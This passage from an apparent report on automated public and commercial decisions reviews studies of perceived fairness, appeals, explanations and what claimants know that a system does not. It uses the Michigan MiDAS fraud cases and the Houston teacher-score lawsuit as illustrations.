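Chen and colleagues also asked what participants believed about each decider, to find out why they thought the human fairer. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3 percent of the gap in perceived fairness, and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3 percent. The belief that the decider understood John's perspective accounted for 12.0 percent, and the belief that John felt able to voice his arguments for only 2.0 percent. These results seem to support the instrumental view. They also seem encouraging for anyone building an accurate machine, since people who come to believe that it is accurate may come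 to think it fair.

However, the percentages explain only why people prefer human judges to algorithms, not why they like hearings. The researchers randomly assigned the judge and the hearing but not participants' beliefs, so the analysis relies on a strong assumption that they acknowledge they cannot verify. For example, participants who disliked the algorithm might have rated it as less accurate for that reason. They doubted the algorithm even though the stories described both it and the human judge as highly accurate. Participants were also judging John's treatment rather than their own, and someone facing jail might care more about being understood.

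The hearing also cannot separate the motives as Lind's late voice did, because John spoke before the decision, to a machine that could supposedly judge his credibility. A participant with purely instrumental motives therefore had good reason to approve.

### Appeals, overseers and people who decide

An agency with an automated system might let claimants appeal, put a person in the process, or do both. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested the two separately in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Their 267 participants read about a bank that had rejected Kim's online loan application. In some versions, a bank employee checked cases where the algorithm's confidence was low. In some, Kim could contest the rejection, either by objecting and sending new information to the same system or by asking a different person to decide again from the original information.

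The right to contest clearly raised ratings of procedural fairness, and the two kinds of appeal did not differ significantly in their effect. The employee's oversight made no difference. In a Bayesian test, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent, the data were about seven times more probable if oversight had no effect than if it had one. Even so, 75 of the 267 participants, including people who had just read that an employee was checking cases, asked for more human involvement when they wrote comments.

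The fairness score averaged seven questions, and most of the improvement from offering an appeal came from one that was close to asking whether Kim could appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Kim's chance to express her views at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when she could contest the decision with new information, and −0.65 when she could ask for a new human decider. Ratings of her influence over the outcome stayed below −1.2 throughout. Participants thought the bank was fairer when it offered an appeal, but they did not think the appeal gave Kim much of a voice. A frustration effect might develop in this situation once she lost the appeal, but the experiment did not follow her that far.

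Human involvement matters more to affected people when the human makes the decision. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) presented 223 participants with a scenario, modelled on a system Amsterdam had proposed, in which a city uses AI to detect illegal holiday rentals. Some were told that the system sent warning letters by itself, and others that a civil servant looked at its output and decided whether to send one. Participants thought the version with the civil servant was more capable, benevolent and honest than the automated one.

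Of these qualities, perceived ability and integrity predicted how fair participants found the process, and benevolence did not. The same two qualities appeared to account for the human decider's advantage. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that accuracy and thoroughness matter most, but it conflicts with a simple version of the group-value model, in which people want a kind official. Integrity isn't purely instrumental, though, because an honest official who applies the rules consistently treats a claimant as an equal, even if he is cold to her. Participants also didn't find the civil servant especially kind. They rated benevolence below the midpoint both with him (−0.49) and without him (−1.68).

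### Reasons that mention the case

An official's explanation of a decision can also show that he has considered the person's case. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, gave 4,250 people in Germany three stories about public authorities: an asylum seeker asks to move nearer his sister, a mother applies for a bilingual daycare place, and a student applies for a master's course. Either an official signed the decision letter, or the letter stated that the process had been fully automatic.

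The researchers also varied the reasons given in the daycare letters. One letter gave none, another stated only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, and a third listed the general criteria. The remaining two applied the criteria to the mother's case. One explained that no places were free at the centres she had chosen, and the other that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

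On a seven-point scale, giving reasons about the individual case raised the fairness ratings of human decisions by about 0.8 points and of automated decisions by more than 1.1, compared with giving no reasons. With the three less specific letters, people rated the human decision at least 0.47 points fairer than the automated one. With individual reasons, the gap shrank to about 0.2, and for university admission it practically disappeared. The experiment tested explanations rather than voice, since applicants could not reply. Still, it suggests that some of what people dislike about automation is the impersonal letter, which is easy to change.

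Telling the mother about centres further away is more useful than telling her that the ones she chose were full, because it gives her something to do next. Yet participants rated the more useful daycare letter as less fair, perhaps because it seemed to blame her for her choices. Across all three stories, the two kinds of reason did about equally well. The empty sentence about applicable regulations gave human decisions almost half the benefit of a proper explanation, and automated decisions about a quarter, so people apparently gave some credit for the appearance of a reason.

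*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) concerns group decisions, but its participants wanted something similar to what people want from decisions about them individually. Some took part through an interview, some through a vote and some through both. They felt heard when they could express themselves and see how the process had used their contributions. Several did not accept majority support as an explanation for the outcome, and one said it was no reason at all.

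Henning and Langenbach's measure also supports Mashaw's worry. They asked separately how fair the decision was and how fairly the applicant was treated, and the two answers had a correlation of 0.88. People who disliked the result tended to dislike the procedure too, though the correlation doesn't show which opinion influenced the other.

### Does an appeal gain value as errors rise?

If people want an appeal in order to correct mistakes, they should want it more when there are more mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this idea by showing 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asking which in each pair they would rather face. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 percent), and whether they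 included an appeal to a human, the option of a human evaluation from the start, an explanation, and an independent audit for bias.

The table gives the average effect of each feature on the probability that a respondent chose a system, and how much that effect changed between the lowest and the highest error rate.

| Feature | Effect on the probability of choice | Change as errors rise from 10 to 30 percent |
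|---|---|---|
| Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 percent | +0.285 | Not applicable |
| A human decides, with AI advice or after AI screening | +0.272 | −0.046 |
| Appeal to a human after rejection | +0.156 | +0.001 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | +0.129 | +0.005 |
| Explanation | +0.128 | +0.010 |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 | +0.012 |

Respondents valued a 20-percentage-point cut in wrongful rejections at 0.285, about as much as having a human decide and nearly twice as much as being able to appeal. But they valued an appeal the same no matter how often the system made mistakes.

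An ordinary statistical test that finds no change may be too weak to detect one. Wang and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. Before examining the data, they decided that any change smaller than 0.05 in either direction would be negligible, then checked whether the data ruled out a larger one. For the appeal, the 90 percent confidence interval ran from −0.020 to 0.022, well inside the limit.

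The value respondents placed on an appeal is far from what it would be if they cared only about correcting errors. Each percentage point of error avoided was worth about 0.014 to them, so an appeal that corrected every wrongful rejection should be worth 0.14 when the system wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants and 0.43 when it rejects 30 percent. An appeal that corrected half of them would be worth half as much, but its value should still triple. Instead, respondents valued an appeal at 0.150 when the error rate was 10 percent and practically the same when it was 30 percent. Even the top of the confidence interval, a rise of 0.022, fits only an appeal that corrects less than 8 percent of wrongful rejections, which would be worth about 0.01 at the lowest error rate, not 0.150.

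Wang and colleagues cautiously conclude that the pattern is consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake. It is also consistent with several instrumental explanations.

The respondents knew that an appeal was available but not how well it worked. They may have suspected that a company that wrongly rejects 30 percent of good applicants also runs bad appeals. This could explain part of the result. To explain all of it, respondents would have had to expect appeals to correct nearly every mistake at the 10 percent rate and only about a third of them at the 30 percent rate, and few people have that much confidence in a company's appeals.

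A better instrumental explanation is that job seekers value an appeal because it gives them another chance at the job. It does so whether or not the first decision was a mistake, and applicants who suspect they are underqualified may value it most. Applicants with this motive want the appeal entirely for its results, not for the sake of accuracy, so its value to them would stay the same whatever the wrongful rejection rate.

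The format of the task may have contributed too. Comparing two systems on six features is tedious, so people may have added up the advantages instead of working out how an appeal interacts with an error rate. If so, the value of each feature would stay roughly constant, as it did for every feature except human decision-making. The respondents were paying some attention, because 92 percent could say afterwards that the error rate had varied. But the choices were hypothetical, and the appeals took no time or effort.

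Human decision-making was the exception. Respondents valued it slightly less at the highest error rate, although they should have valued it more if they wanted it for correcting errors. The fall was not significant in an alternative statistical model, so it may mean little. Respondents also slightly preferred a human who decides with AI advice to a human who sees only the applicants the AI has passed. More tellingly, this preference did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common, even though only the first human could accept someone the AI would reject.

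Whatever their reasons for wanting an appeal, these people did not want one any less when the system was more accurate, at least down to an error rate of 10 percent. An agency that removes its appeals because its new software makes fewer mistakes should expect complaints from people who accept that the software is better.

### From fairness to trust and compliance

A procedure has acceptance value only if it increases trust or compliance, so a high fairness rating is not enough to show it. Chen and colleagues, like Henning and Langenbach, justify studying perceived fairness partly by citing Tyler's finding that people obey the law in part because they regard it as fair. None of the experiments on automated decisions described here measured whether people obeyed a real decision. The experiments support the claim that hearings, appeals and reasons make a procedure seem fairer, but the evidence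 that perceived fairness increases compliance comes from studies of human authorities.

People may go along with a practice even when they doubt its legitimacy. Wang and colleagues asked job seekers whether employers had the right to use AI in hiring, and whether they intended to apply to employers that did. People who thought the practice legitimate were more willing to apply (the correlation was 0.65). But intention to apply averaged 3.24 out of 5, against 2.85 for legitimacy, and about one respondent in thirteen doubted the practice and planned to apply anyway. People who need work cannot be selective about employers. A benefits claimant has even less choice, because there is no rival agency. She will answer its next letter whether or not she respects the agency, so her compliance is poor evidence that it treated her fairly.

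Wang and colleagues note an older finding by Brockner and Wiesenfeld that procedural fairness matters most to people who receive an unfavourable outcome. If the benefits agency wants to know whether its hearings earn trust, it should ask the 2,000 people it refused, because the 8,000 it approved have less reason to care how it decided.

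## Estimating what affected people know that the system does not

Job seekers want to be able to appeal no matter how accurate the system is. But an appeal can correct a wrong decision only if someone provides information the system lacked. Usually that has to be the affected person, and her chances of success depend on what kind of information she has and whether it would change the result.

### What a person can add

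The simplest input is a correction, such as a claimant pointing out that the second income on her file is her brother's. People are usually the best source on their own jobs, addresses and households, because they know these firsthand and the database contains only a copied entry. They are less reliable about events they didn't see. Someone may honestly deny owing money to a collection company she has never heard of, because she doesn't know that her dentist sold her unpaid bill to it.

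A file can also be accurate but lack a relevant fact. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give an example from emergency medicine. Doctors judge how dangerous a case of internal bleeding is using the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts about the patient, such as pulse and blood pressure. Blood-thinning drugs make severe bleeding more likely, but the score does not include them, and the records of a patient who has rarely seen a doctor may not mention them either. The patient knows which pills she takes but may not know that they matter, so somebody has to ask her.

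The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that a decision-maker may ignore relevant information if getting it would take more effort than it is worth. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out in reply that people are often willing to volunteer what they know, so getting it would take almost no effort. A system that gives them no way to volunteer it may therefore fail Schauer's own test.

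Some circumstances are so unusual that no designer would think of a field for them. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. The formula may be excellent, but it is based on evenings when he could walk, so anyone who knows about the leg should overrule it. Blood thinners, by contrast, are common enough that a hospital could add a question about them and estimate their effect from past patients.

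Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, looked for such circumstances. Hundreds of researchers had tried to predict American teenagers' school grades at 15 from 12,942 pieces of information that a long-running study had collected between birth and age nine. The best model explained only about 19 percent of the variation. Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose children had done much better or worse than predicted. One boy, Charles, attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him, but during the term whose grades were being predicted he worked in the basement and often played video games. His grade average was 1.75 out of 4, compared with a predicted 3.15. Another child, Bella, had lost her father.

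The interviews turned up no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. This suggests that an agency cannot solve the problem by lengthening its form, although one open question about recent changes might help. The value of asking also depends on timing. When Charles was nine, his mother could not have told anyone about the basement because it had not happened yet. Her knowledge would be useful to a school deciding today whether he needs remedial lessons, since the school's records may not show the event.

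Knowing about a circumstance is easier than knowing how much it matters. Meehl's example is persuasive because anyone can see how a broken leg would affect plans for an evening out. A borrower who has had a bad year but feels sure the next will be better can't judge her own risk as easily. She would need to know what share of people with a similar year and similar confidence repaid, and the lender is much more likely to have that base rate. Meehl and two colleagues warned in 1989 that experts who are free to override a formula tend to see too many exceptions; people judging their own cases have even more reason to do so.

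The last kind of input is a reason why the rule gives a bad result, even when the data is correct and the prediction sound. Many American states limit how far car insurers may count "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse, against a customer. Bereavement can cause money trouble, which may well make an insurance claim more likely. A widow can accept this and still argue that her husband's death should not raise her premium. She is well placed to notice an absurd result, since she may be the only person who looks at how the rule treated her, but she is less able to predict what would happen if everyone with a similar argument succeeded.

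### When an answer would change the decision

A true and relevant fact may not change the decision. Suppose a claimant's recorded income is $500 a month over the eligibility limit, and she proves that $100 of it is a mistake. Correcting the error makes her file more accurate, but she is still ineligible because her income is $400 over the limit.

Decision theorists handle this with the value of information. For each answer a person might give, they ask whether it would lead the decider to do something different and how much better that would be. They multiply the gain by the probability of the answer, and add up the results:

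V = Σ P(a) × G(a)

V is the value of asking, P(a) is the probability of answer a, and G(a) is the gain from switching to the decision that is best given that answer. G(a) is zero if the original decision is still the best one.

At the invented benefits agency, a refused claimant has a 20 percent chance of actually qualifying. Suppose a wrong denial does $3,000 of harm and a wrong grant does $2,000. Upholding the refusal has an expected harm of $600 (20 percent of $3,000), and reversing it has an expected harm of $1,600 (80 percent of $2,000). The agency should therefore uphold the refusal unless the chance that she qualifies rises above 40 percent.

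Now suppose the agency asks for a letter from her employer, that 15 percent of refused claimants can supply a helpful one, and that 80 percent of those people qualify. For them, upholding the refusal would do an expected $2,400 of harm and reversing it would do $400, so reversing it gains $2,000. For everyone else, the chance of qualifying falls to about 9 percent and the refusal stands. The request is worth 0.15 × $2,000, or $300 per claimant, so it is a good idea if it costs $100.

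Suppose the agency instead asks whether a claimant's hours vary from month to month. Say 40 percent answer yes, and 35 percent of them qualify, compared with 10 percent of the others. The answers help the agency predict who qualifies, but neither answer raises a claimant's probability of qualifying above the 40 percent needed for approval. The agency would refuse the claim either way, so the question is worth nothing. If a wrong denial did $6,000 of harm, the threshold would drop to 25 percent and the agency would approve claimants who answered yes. The same question would then be worth $320 per claimant, although the claimants would know no more than before.

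A real agency usually has to apply a legal standard of proof instead of weighing costs in dollars, but a standard of proof is also a threshold, so the same logic applies.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, build on this idea to criticize the usual argument for human review, that the human knows something the model doesn't. They compared a chest X-ray model with five radiologists who had read 500 images for five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of reader and condition. When they counted a false alarm and a missed illness as equally bad, the readings that most improved the prediction also tended to be the most useful for the decision in all 25 combinations. When they counted a false alarm as five times worse than a missed illness, the same readings had no decision value in 18 of the 25 combinations. Even among the tenth of images where radiologist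 and model disagreed most, the reading had no estimated decision value in 97.4 percent of cases on average.

Where the file itself may be wrong, it would be a mistake for an agency to invite input mainly from people who narrowly miss the limit. A claimant with a stranger's salary on her record appears to be thousands of dollars over, and one correction could bring her well under. The agency would be using the figure she wants to dispute to decide whether to listen to her.

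### Errors people found in their credit reports

Congress required the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, to study the accuracy of credit reports. Lenders rely on these reports, and on scores computed from them, to decide quickly whether to lend and at what price. Three national credit agencies sort data from about 30,000 organizations into files on some 200 million people, and they sometimes attach a record to the wrong person.

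The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) describes the main study, which the agency completed in 2012. The researchers chose 1,001 consumers to match the national distribution of credit scores. Pilot studies had shown that people with low scores were less likely to volunteer and more likely to have errors in their credit reports, so the researchers sent them more invitations and paid them more.

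Each participant went through all three of their credit reports by phone with a researcher. If they found an error that could affect the participant's score, the researcher drafted a dispute letter, and the participant signed and posted it like any other customer. At least eight weeks later, the researchers obtained new copies of the disputed reports and had the scores recalculated.

| Result | Consumers | Share of participants |
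|---|---|---|
| Took part | 1,001 | 100% |
| Reported at least one potentially material error | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had a different credit score as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

Most people who disputed something got a change, but only about a quarter of those who got a change reached a better risk tier, which might have earned them a cheaper car loan. More than half of the score changes were smaller than 20 points. The value of the corrected information depended on whether it moved the person into a better tier. The FTC notes that a change of 25 points may do little for someone who stays in the same tier, while one or two points can matter to someone at the edge.

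The figures probably overstate what people would achieve alone, since each participant had an expert guide and a letter ready to sign. In another respect they understate the errors, because nobody has much reason to report a mistake in their own favour. (Nine people's scores did fall after the corrections.)

Whether a report changed after a dispute does not prove whether the consumer was right. The credit agencies rejected every dispute from 56 participants and accepted only some of the disputes from another 109. A year later, the researchers interviewed 121 people who still had a disputed item on file. Most of them, 84, still thought that something was wrong, but 37 now accepted that the original entry was correct, so people do make mistakes about their own records.

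The study is also old. By the end of 2013, the industry had changed its systems to let people upload supporting documents, and lenders investigating a dispute had to look at them. The 26 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how many credit reports contain errors today, and a worse one for benefits files. The study's finding that only some of the errors people found led to corrections that helped them is more likely to still hold.

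### Knowledge that no model has

Credit reports show that people can correct data. It is harder to tell whether they also know things that would improve a prediction made from correct data. Comparing the accuracy of people and models won't answer this question. A doctor who notices a crucial fact but weighs the rest of the evidence poorly can be less accurate than a model that weighs nine ordinary facts well, even though the model would improve if it had the fact she noticed.

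Alur and colleagues designed a test that avoids this problem. It pairs patients who have identical model inputs and swaps the doctors' decisions about them. If the doctors knew nothing beyond those inputs, the swaps would remove mistakes about as often as they added them. The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, using the nine inputs of the Glasgow-Blatchford score. In 1,000 pairs with identical inputs, 42 swaps would have made the decisions worse and 2 would have made them better, a difference that chance alone would very rarely produce.

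The doctors were nonetheless less accurate overall than a rule of admitting everyone who scored above 1. They made the right choice between admitting and discharging a patient 55 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the rule. The rule caught 98 percent of the patients who needed hospital care, and the doctors caught 99 percent. The doctors' extra knowledge was real, but in 956 of the 1,000 pairs a swap would have made no difference, because the doctors had treated both patients alike or the patients had fared alike. The test also can't show where the knowledge came from. Doctors may have asked about blood thinners or just seen how ill someone looked.

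In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024; a different Shah from the critic of human review) show that a hospital can sometimes identify in advance which cases a human could improve. Eight leading models and three radiologists examined 500 chest X-rays for signs of a collapsed lung, and on average the radiologists did no better than the models. But all eight models predicted a collapse for 148 of the patients, nearly 30 percent. Some of these patients were healthy, and the models could not distinguish them from the rest. The radiologists correctly cleared between 19 and 48 percent of the healthy ones.

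They also missed between 7 and 27 percent of the patients in this group who had a collapsed lung, so whether a hospital should rely on them here depends on how much worse it is to miss a collapse than to treat a healthy person. The radiologists saw only the images, so a doctor who could also question the patient might have done better. For an agency, agreement among several models is weak evidence that a case is easy, because the models may all lack the same fact.

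According to *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), testing whether people know something that no algorithm could supply may help policymakers decide whether to automate a task. Shah and colleagues object that such a test would count knowledge that never changes a decision. Their objection seems right, but it applies only when the test finds such knowledge, in which case the agency still has to check whether it would change anyone's result. If a well-run test finds that reviewers add no information, they can't improve outcomes either, at least on that task.

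Benefits claimants, unlike doctors, are not experts. *Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) studies people whose situation is closer to theirs. It compares newly unemployed Germans' own forecasts of whether they would find work within six months with forecasts from their caseworkers and from a machine-learning model trained on administrative records. Of the 1,158 job seekers, about 48 percent said they were certain to find a job, and only about 9 percent put their chances below 50 percent. Earlier research had found that job seekers were too optimistic on average.

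Yet their answers sometimes contained information that the model lacked. Another version of the paper, *Predicting re-employment*, adds that the caseworkers' assessments did too, to a lesser extent. On this evidence, a claimant's estimate of her risk can help distinguish her from other claimants even though it is unreliable taken literally. If nearly everyone overrates their chances, someone who says only 60 percent may know about a bad back or a shrinking trade, and a model trained on enough past answers can learn to correct for the general optimism. Van den Berg and colleagues therefore suggest using people's own assessments as an input to the model.

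An independent company conducted the survey and promised confidentiality, so the job seekers had nothing to gain by distorting their answers. If an agency used the same question to decide who got an expensive training course, people would soon learn which answer to give.

### From 400 wrong denials to 40 corrections

All this makes it possible to estimate how many errors participation could correct at the invented agency, which wrongly refuses 400 people a year. Call a fact or reason decisive if it would reverse the refusal once a decider accepted it. Suppose that 60 percent of the 400 hold something decisive, which is 240 people. Of these, 30 percent contest the refusal, leaving 72. Of the 72, 80 percent get their point across in a form the agency can use, leaving about 58. The decider believes 70 percent of those, and about 40 people get the benefit they were due:

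400 × 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 40

The procedure corrects only one wrong denial in ten, even though none of the four rates looks alarming and three are well above half. The table shows what would happen if the agency improved one rate and left the others unchanged.

| Step | Rate now | Corrections if the rate rose by 10 points | Corrections if the rate were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a decisive fact or reason | 60% | 47 | 67 |
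| Contests the refusal | 30% | 54 | 134 |
| Gets it across in usable form | 80% | 45 | 50 |
| Is believed | 70% | 46 | 58 |

Because the rates multiply, ten extra points help most where the rate is lowest. Money is therefore best spent on getting more people to contest, unless each point gained there costs far more than it would elsewhere. Doubling the share who contest, from 30 to 60 percent, would produce about 81 corrections, compared with 72 from having both perfect forms and perfect deciders.

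The credit-report study suggests that this step is weak even among people who have already disputed something. Of the 84 people who still believed their reports were wrong, half planned to give up. The most common reason, given for 40 percent of the abandoned disputes, was that the item wasn't important or they had no interest in pursuing it. For another 23 percent, they said they didn't have the time. A refused benefit matters more than an outdated entry on a credit report, but someone who has just lost her income may have even less time and energy for paperwork.

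The calculation assumes that people who now stay silent have cases as good as those of people who contest, which may not be true. If deciders believed only half of the people who newly contest, perhaps because these people had kept fewer documents, doubling the number who contest would produce about 69 corrections. That is slightly fewer than perfect forms and deciders would produce, but still a large improvement on 40, and no agency will have perfect deciders. Demanding less proof would raise the share who are believed, but it would also create wrong grants.

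The first rate is the hardest for a participation procedure to change, though it is not completely fixed. A claimant who learns that the agency treated her best month as typical may realize that an old payslip is decisive. But such information does not help people whose denials come from faults they cannot see. If everyone who held a decisive fact contested, explained it clearly and was believed, the agency would correct 240 of its 400 wrong denials. It would have to find the other 160 by checking its own software and data.

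## Telling people enough for them to answer

At the invented benefits agency, 240 of the people it wrongly refuses each year have a fact or reason that would reverse the refusal, but only 72 of them contest it. Some of the rest don't know that the agency has refused them. Others know, but can't tell which facts about their lives would answer the refusal. Better notice could help both groups.

Suppose the benefit has an income limit of $2,000 a month. A claimant earns $1,800, but her file also shows $500 from a second job, which is her brother's. The software adds the two, gets $2,300 and refuses her. To object well, she needs to know:

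1. that the agency has refused her;
2. what data it used, including the $500;
3. the rule or the main factors, in this case the $2,000 limit;
4. what would have changed the result, so that she can tell whether the $500 is worth arguing about;
5. how to reply, and by when.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that American law should let individuals contest decisions made by AI. They consider an explanation of the decision essential to contesting it. Metikoš and van Domselaar quote them as calling contestation without one a "meaningless endeavor".

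The consumers in the FTC's study found errors without knowing how a lender's score used each entry, because they could read their credit reports. Someone who has neither the data nor the reasons can only protest that she deserves the benefit and hope that she happens to mention the right thing.

### What each kind of explanation lets a person dispute

The agency could explain the same refusal in several ways.

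| Kind of explanation | What the agency might write | What the claimant could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| General | "We refuse claims when household income is above the limit." | The rule, for example because it ignores childcare costs |
| Case-specific | "We counted $1,800 in wages and $500 from a second job. The limit is $2,000." | The data, because the second job is her brother's |
| Counterfactual | "Had your income been $300 lower, we would have approved you." | Very little, unless she also sees the figures |
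| Plausible but unfaithful | "Your work history is too irregular." | Her work history, which played no part |
| Design | "We use tax records because payslips cost more to collect." | The choice of source, which may be out of date |

General explanations describe the rule but not the person's case, so they mostly help people who want to offer a reason. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju, 2023) argues that organizations should also justify their design choices, such as why they chose one data source or left some groups out of the data. Few claimants with rent due will read such an account, but a legal-aid office that sees hundreds of refusals might, and it could find a fault that affects all of them.

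The counterfactual is the easiest to misuse. The one in the table is true, because $300 less income would have brought the recorded total down to the limit. The claimant may take it as advice, give up $300 worth of shifts a month, apply again and get the benefit. But her real income was already $200 under the limit. She would then be losing $3,600 a year in wages to qualify for a benefit the agency already owed her, and her brother's $500 would still be on her file.

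The agency could have told her, just as truthfully, that it would have approved her without the second job, and that would have shown her the mistake. Most refusals have many true counterfactuals, and somebody has to choose which ones to give. A designer who wants to give practical advice will choose changes that an applicant can make, such as paying off a credit card. To help applicants contest a decision, the agency should vary the entries most likely to be wrong and print the recorded figures next to them.

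Few studies have tested whether explanations help people catch mistakes. Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju objected in 2023 that most studies treated explanations as ends in themselves. Henning and Langenbach's letters made decisions seem fairer, but nobody asked the participants to spot a wrong decision.

A better experiment would compare people who were wrongly refused with people who were correctly refused. Suppose that 30 percent of each group now appeals. If a friendlier letter raised both rates to 45 percent, the invented agency would receive 60 more appeals from the 400 people it had wrongly refused and 240 more from the 1,600 it had correctly refused. An informative letter should bring more appeals from the first group and fewer from the second, because it also shows people when they have no case.

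### A good credit score and a refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. It also gives many of them the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the result. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the required information meant an explanation of the individual decision or only of the system in general. *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally* (Mostowy, 2022) describes the dispute and argues that the right to contest settles it.

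The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, has since reasoned similarly in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit firm told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this did not match the profile the phone company had used, which rated her unable to afford the €10. Because the score CK received was favourable, she had little in it to contest.

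The Court reasoned that people can't make full use of their rights to give their view on an automated decision and contest it unless they understand the reasons for it. The right to information is meant to give them that understanding, so companies must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A merely plausible account isn't enough. Nor is a complex formula or a description of every step, because few people could understand either. Companies also can't refuse just by calling the information a trade secret. They must show the disputed material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

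The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. This would be risky on its own, as the case of the claimant who gave up her shifts shows. But the Court added that people have a separate right to see their data and check that it is correct. A company that answers both requests in one letter gives the person what she needs. If it waits for her to make the second request, she probably never will. The GDPR also normally allows a company a month to answer, which is too long for someone who has 14 days to reply to an accusation.

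The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap because, as Metikoš and van Domselaar point out, it also applies when an AI system helps a person decide. In high-risk uses, which include many decisions about benefits, credit and jobs, people can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so designers will need to check the amended text to see which systems Article 86 covers now.

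### Michigan's fraud questionnaires

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to find and decide cases of benefit fraud. The court record in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) shows how notice can fail at nearly every point.

MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported. If an employer gave only a total for the quarter, the software divided it equally over the 13 weeks. Someone who was out of work in April and found a job in June would therefore appear to have earned wages in April while claiming benefits. A mismatch triggered a questionnaire, which asked the claimant whether she had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers, including "I needed the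 money". If she chose that one, the software found her guilty of fraud, even if she had answered no to the first question.

Many people never saw the questionnaire. Those who had opted for email got a generic message that asked them to check their online account and didn't mention fraud. The agency kept posting letters to addresses even after earlier letters had been returned. Because MiDAS covered six years of past claims, it also sent questionnaires to people who had stopped claiming and had little reason to check their accounts. Recipients had 10 days to respond online or 14 by post, and the software treated a missing reply as proof of intentional fraud. It ordered one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, to repay $7,095 and added a penalty of $28,380.

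The form did not help much even when it arrived. The agency told people that there was a question about their eligibility, but not what it suspected or why. State officials later defended the forms by pointing out that the claimants who sued had not found them confusing. In its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the court replied that the claimants had understood the forms but not why the agency suspected them. A readability test would have missed this problem. The judge thought the state could fix it cheaply by adding a basic reason to the standard form.

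MiDAS was involved in the fraud cases of 67,740 people. After a legal settlement, examiners reviewed the findings and overturned every one that was based on a failure to respond. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a state review found an error rate of 93 percent in cases the computer had decided, and Courthouse News reported that at least 20,000 people were wrongly accused. The 93 percent rate does not apply to all 67,740 people, because staff took part in some of the decisions. Michigan's Auditor General concluded in 2016 that the agency needed to give claimants the facts and reasoning behind its accusations, and rated its failure to do so in the most serious category.

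Treating silence as a confession is especially dangerous when notice is poor. Suppose that 10 percent of the people a system flags have committed fraud, and that 75 percent of them ignore the letter. Half of the honest people fail to reply too, mostly because they never saw it. The chance that a silent person committed fraud is then

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 0.14

Silence raises the probability only from 10 to 14 percent, so an agency that accused everyone who did not reply would be wrong six times out of seven.

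Better wording would not have reached everyone in Michigan. Someone opened Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, and Cahoo admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails, though vague emails with no hint of urgency are easy to delete. The officials won in the end. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Sutton (2023) wrote for the appeals court that the state had offered the four remaining claimants several protections before taking any benefits away, and that the claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law. That standard protects officials when the law was unclear at the time, so the ruling is weak evidence that the letters were good enough.

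### Scores that nobody could check

A person can also receive a specific result without being able to check whether it is right. The Houston school district used students' test results and EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS, to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to the students' progress. Teachers could lose their jobs because of their scores, and their union sued.

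In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. SAS, which calculated the scores, kept its code secret, and the district did not audit the results. An expert working for the teachers could not reproduce the scores, although he had far more access than any teacher would get. To correct even a proven mistake in one teacher's data, the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which might have changed other people's scores. The judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. The parties settled that year, and the district agreed to stop using unverifiable scores to dismiss teachers.

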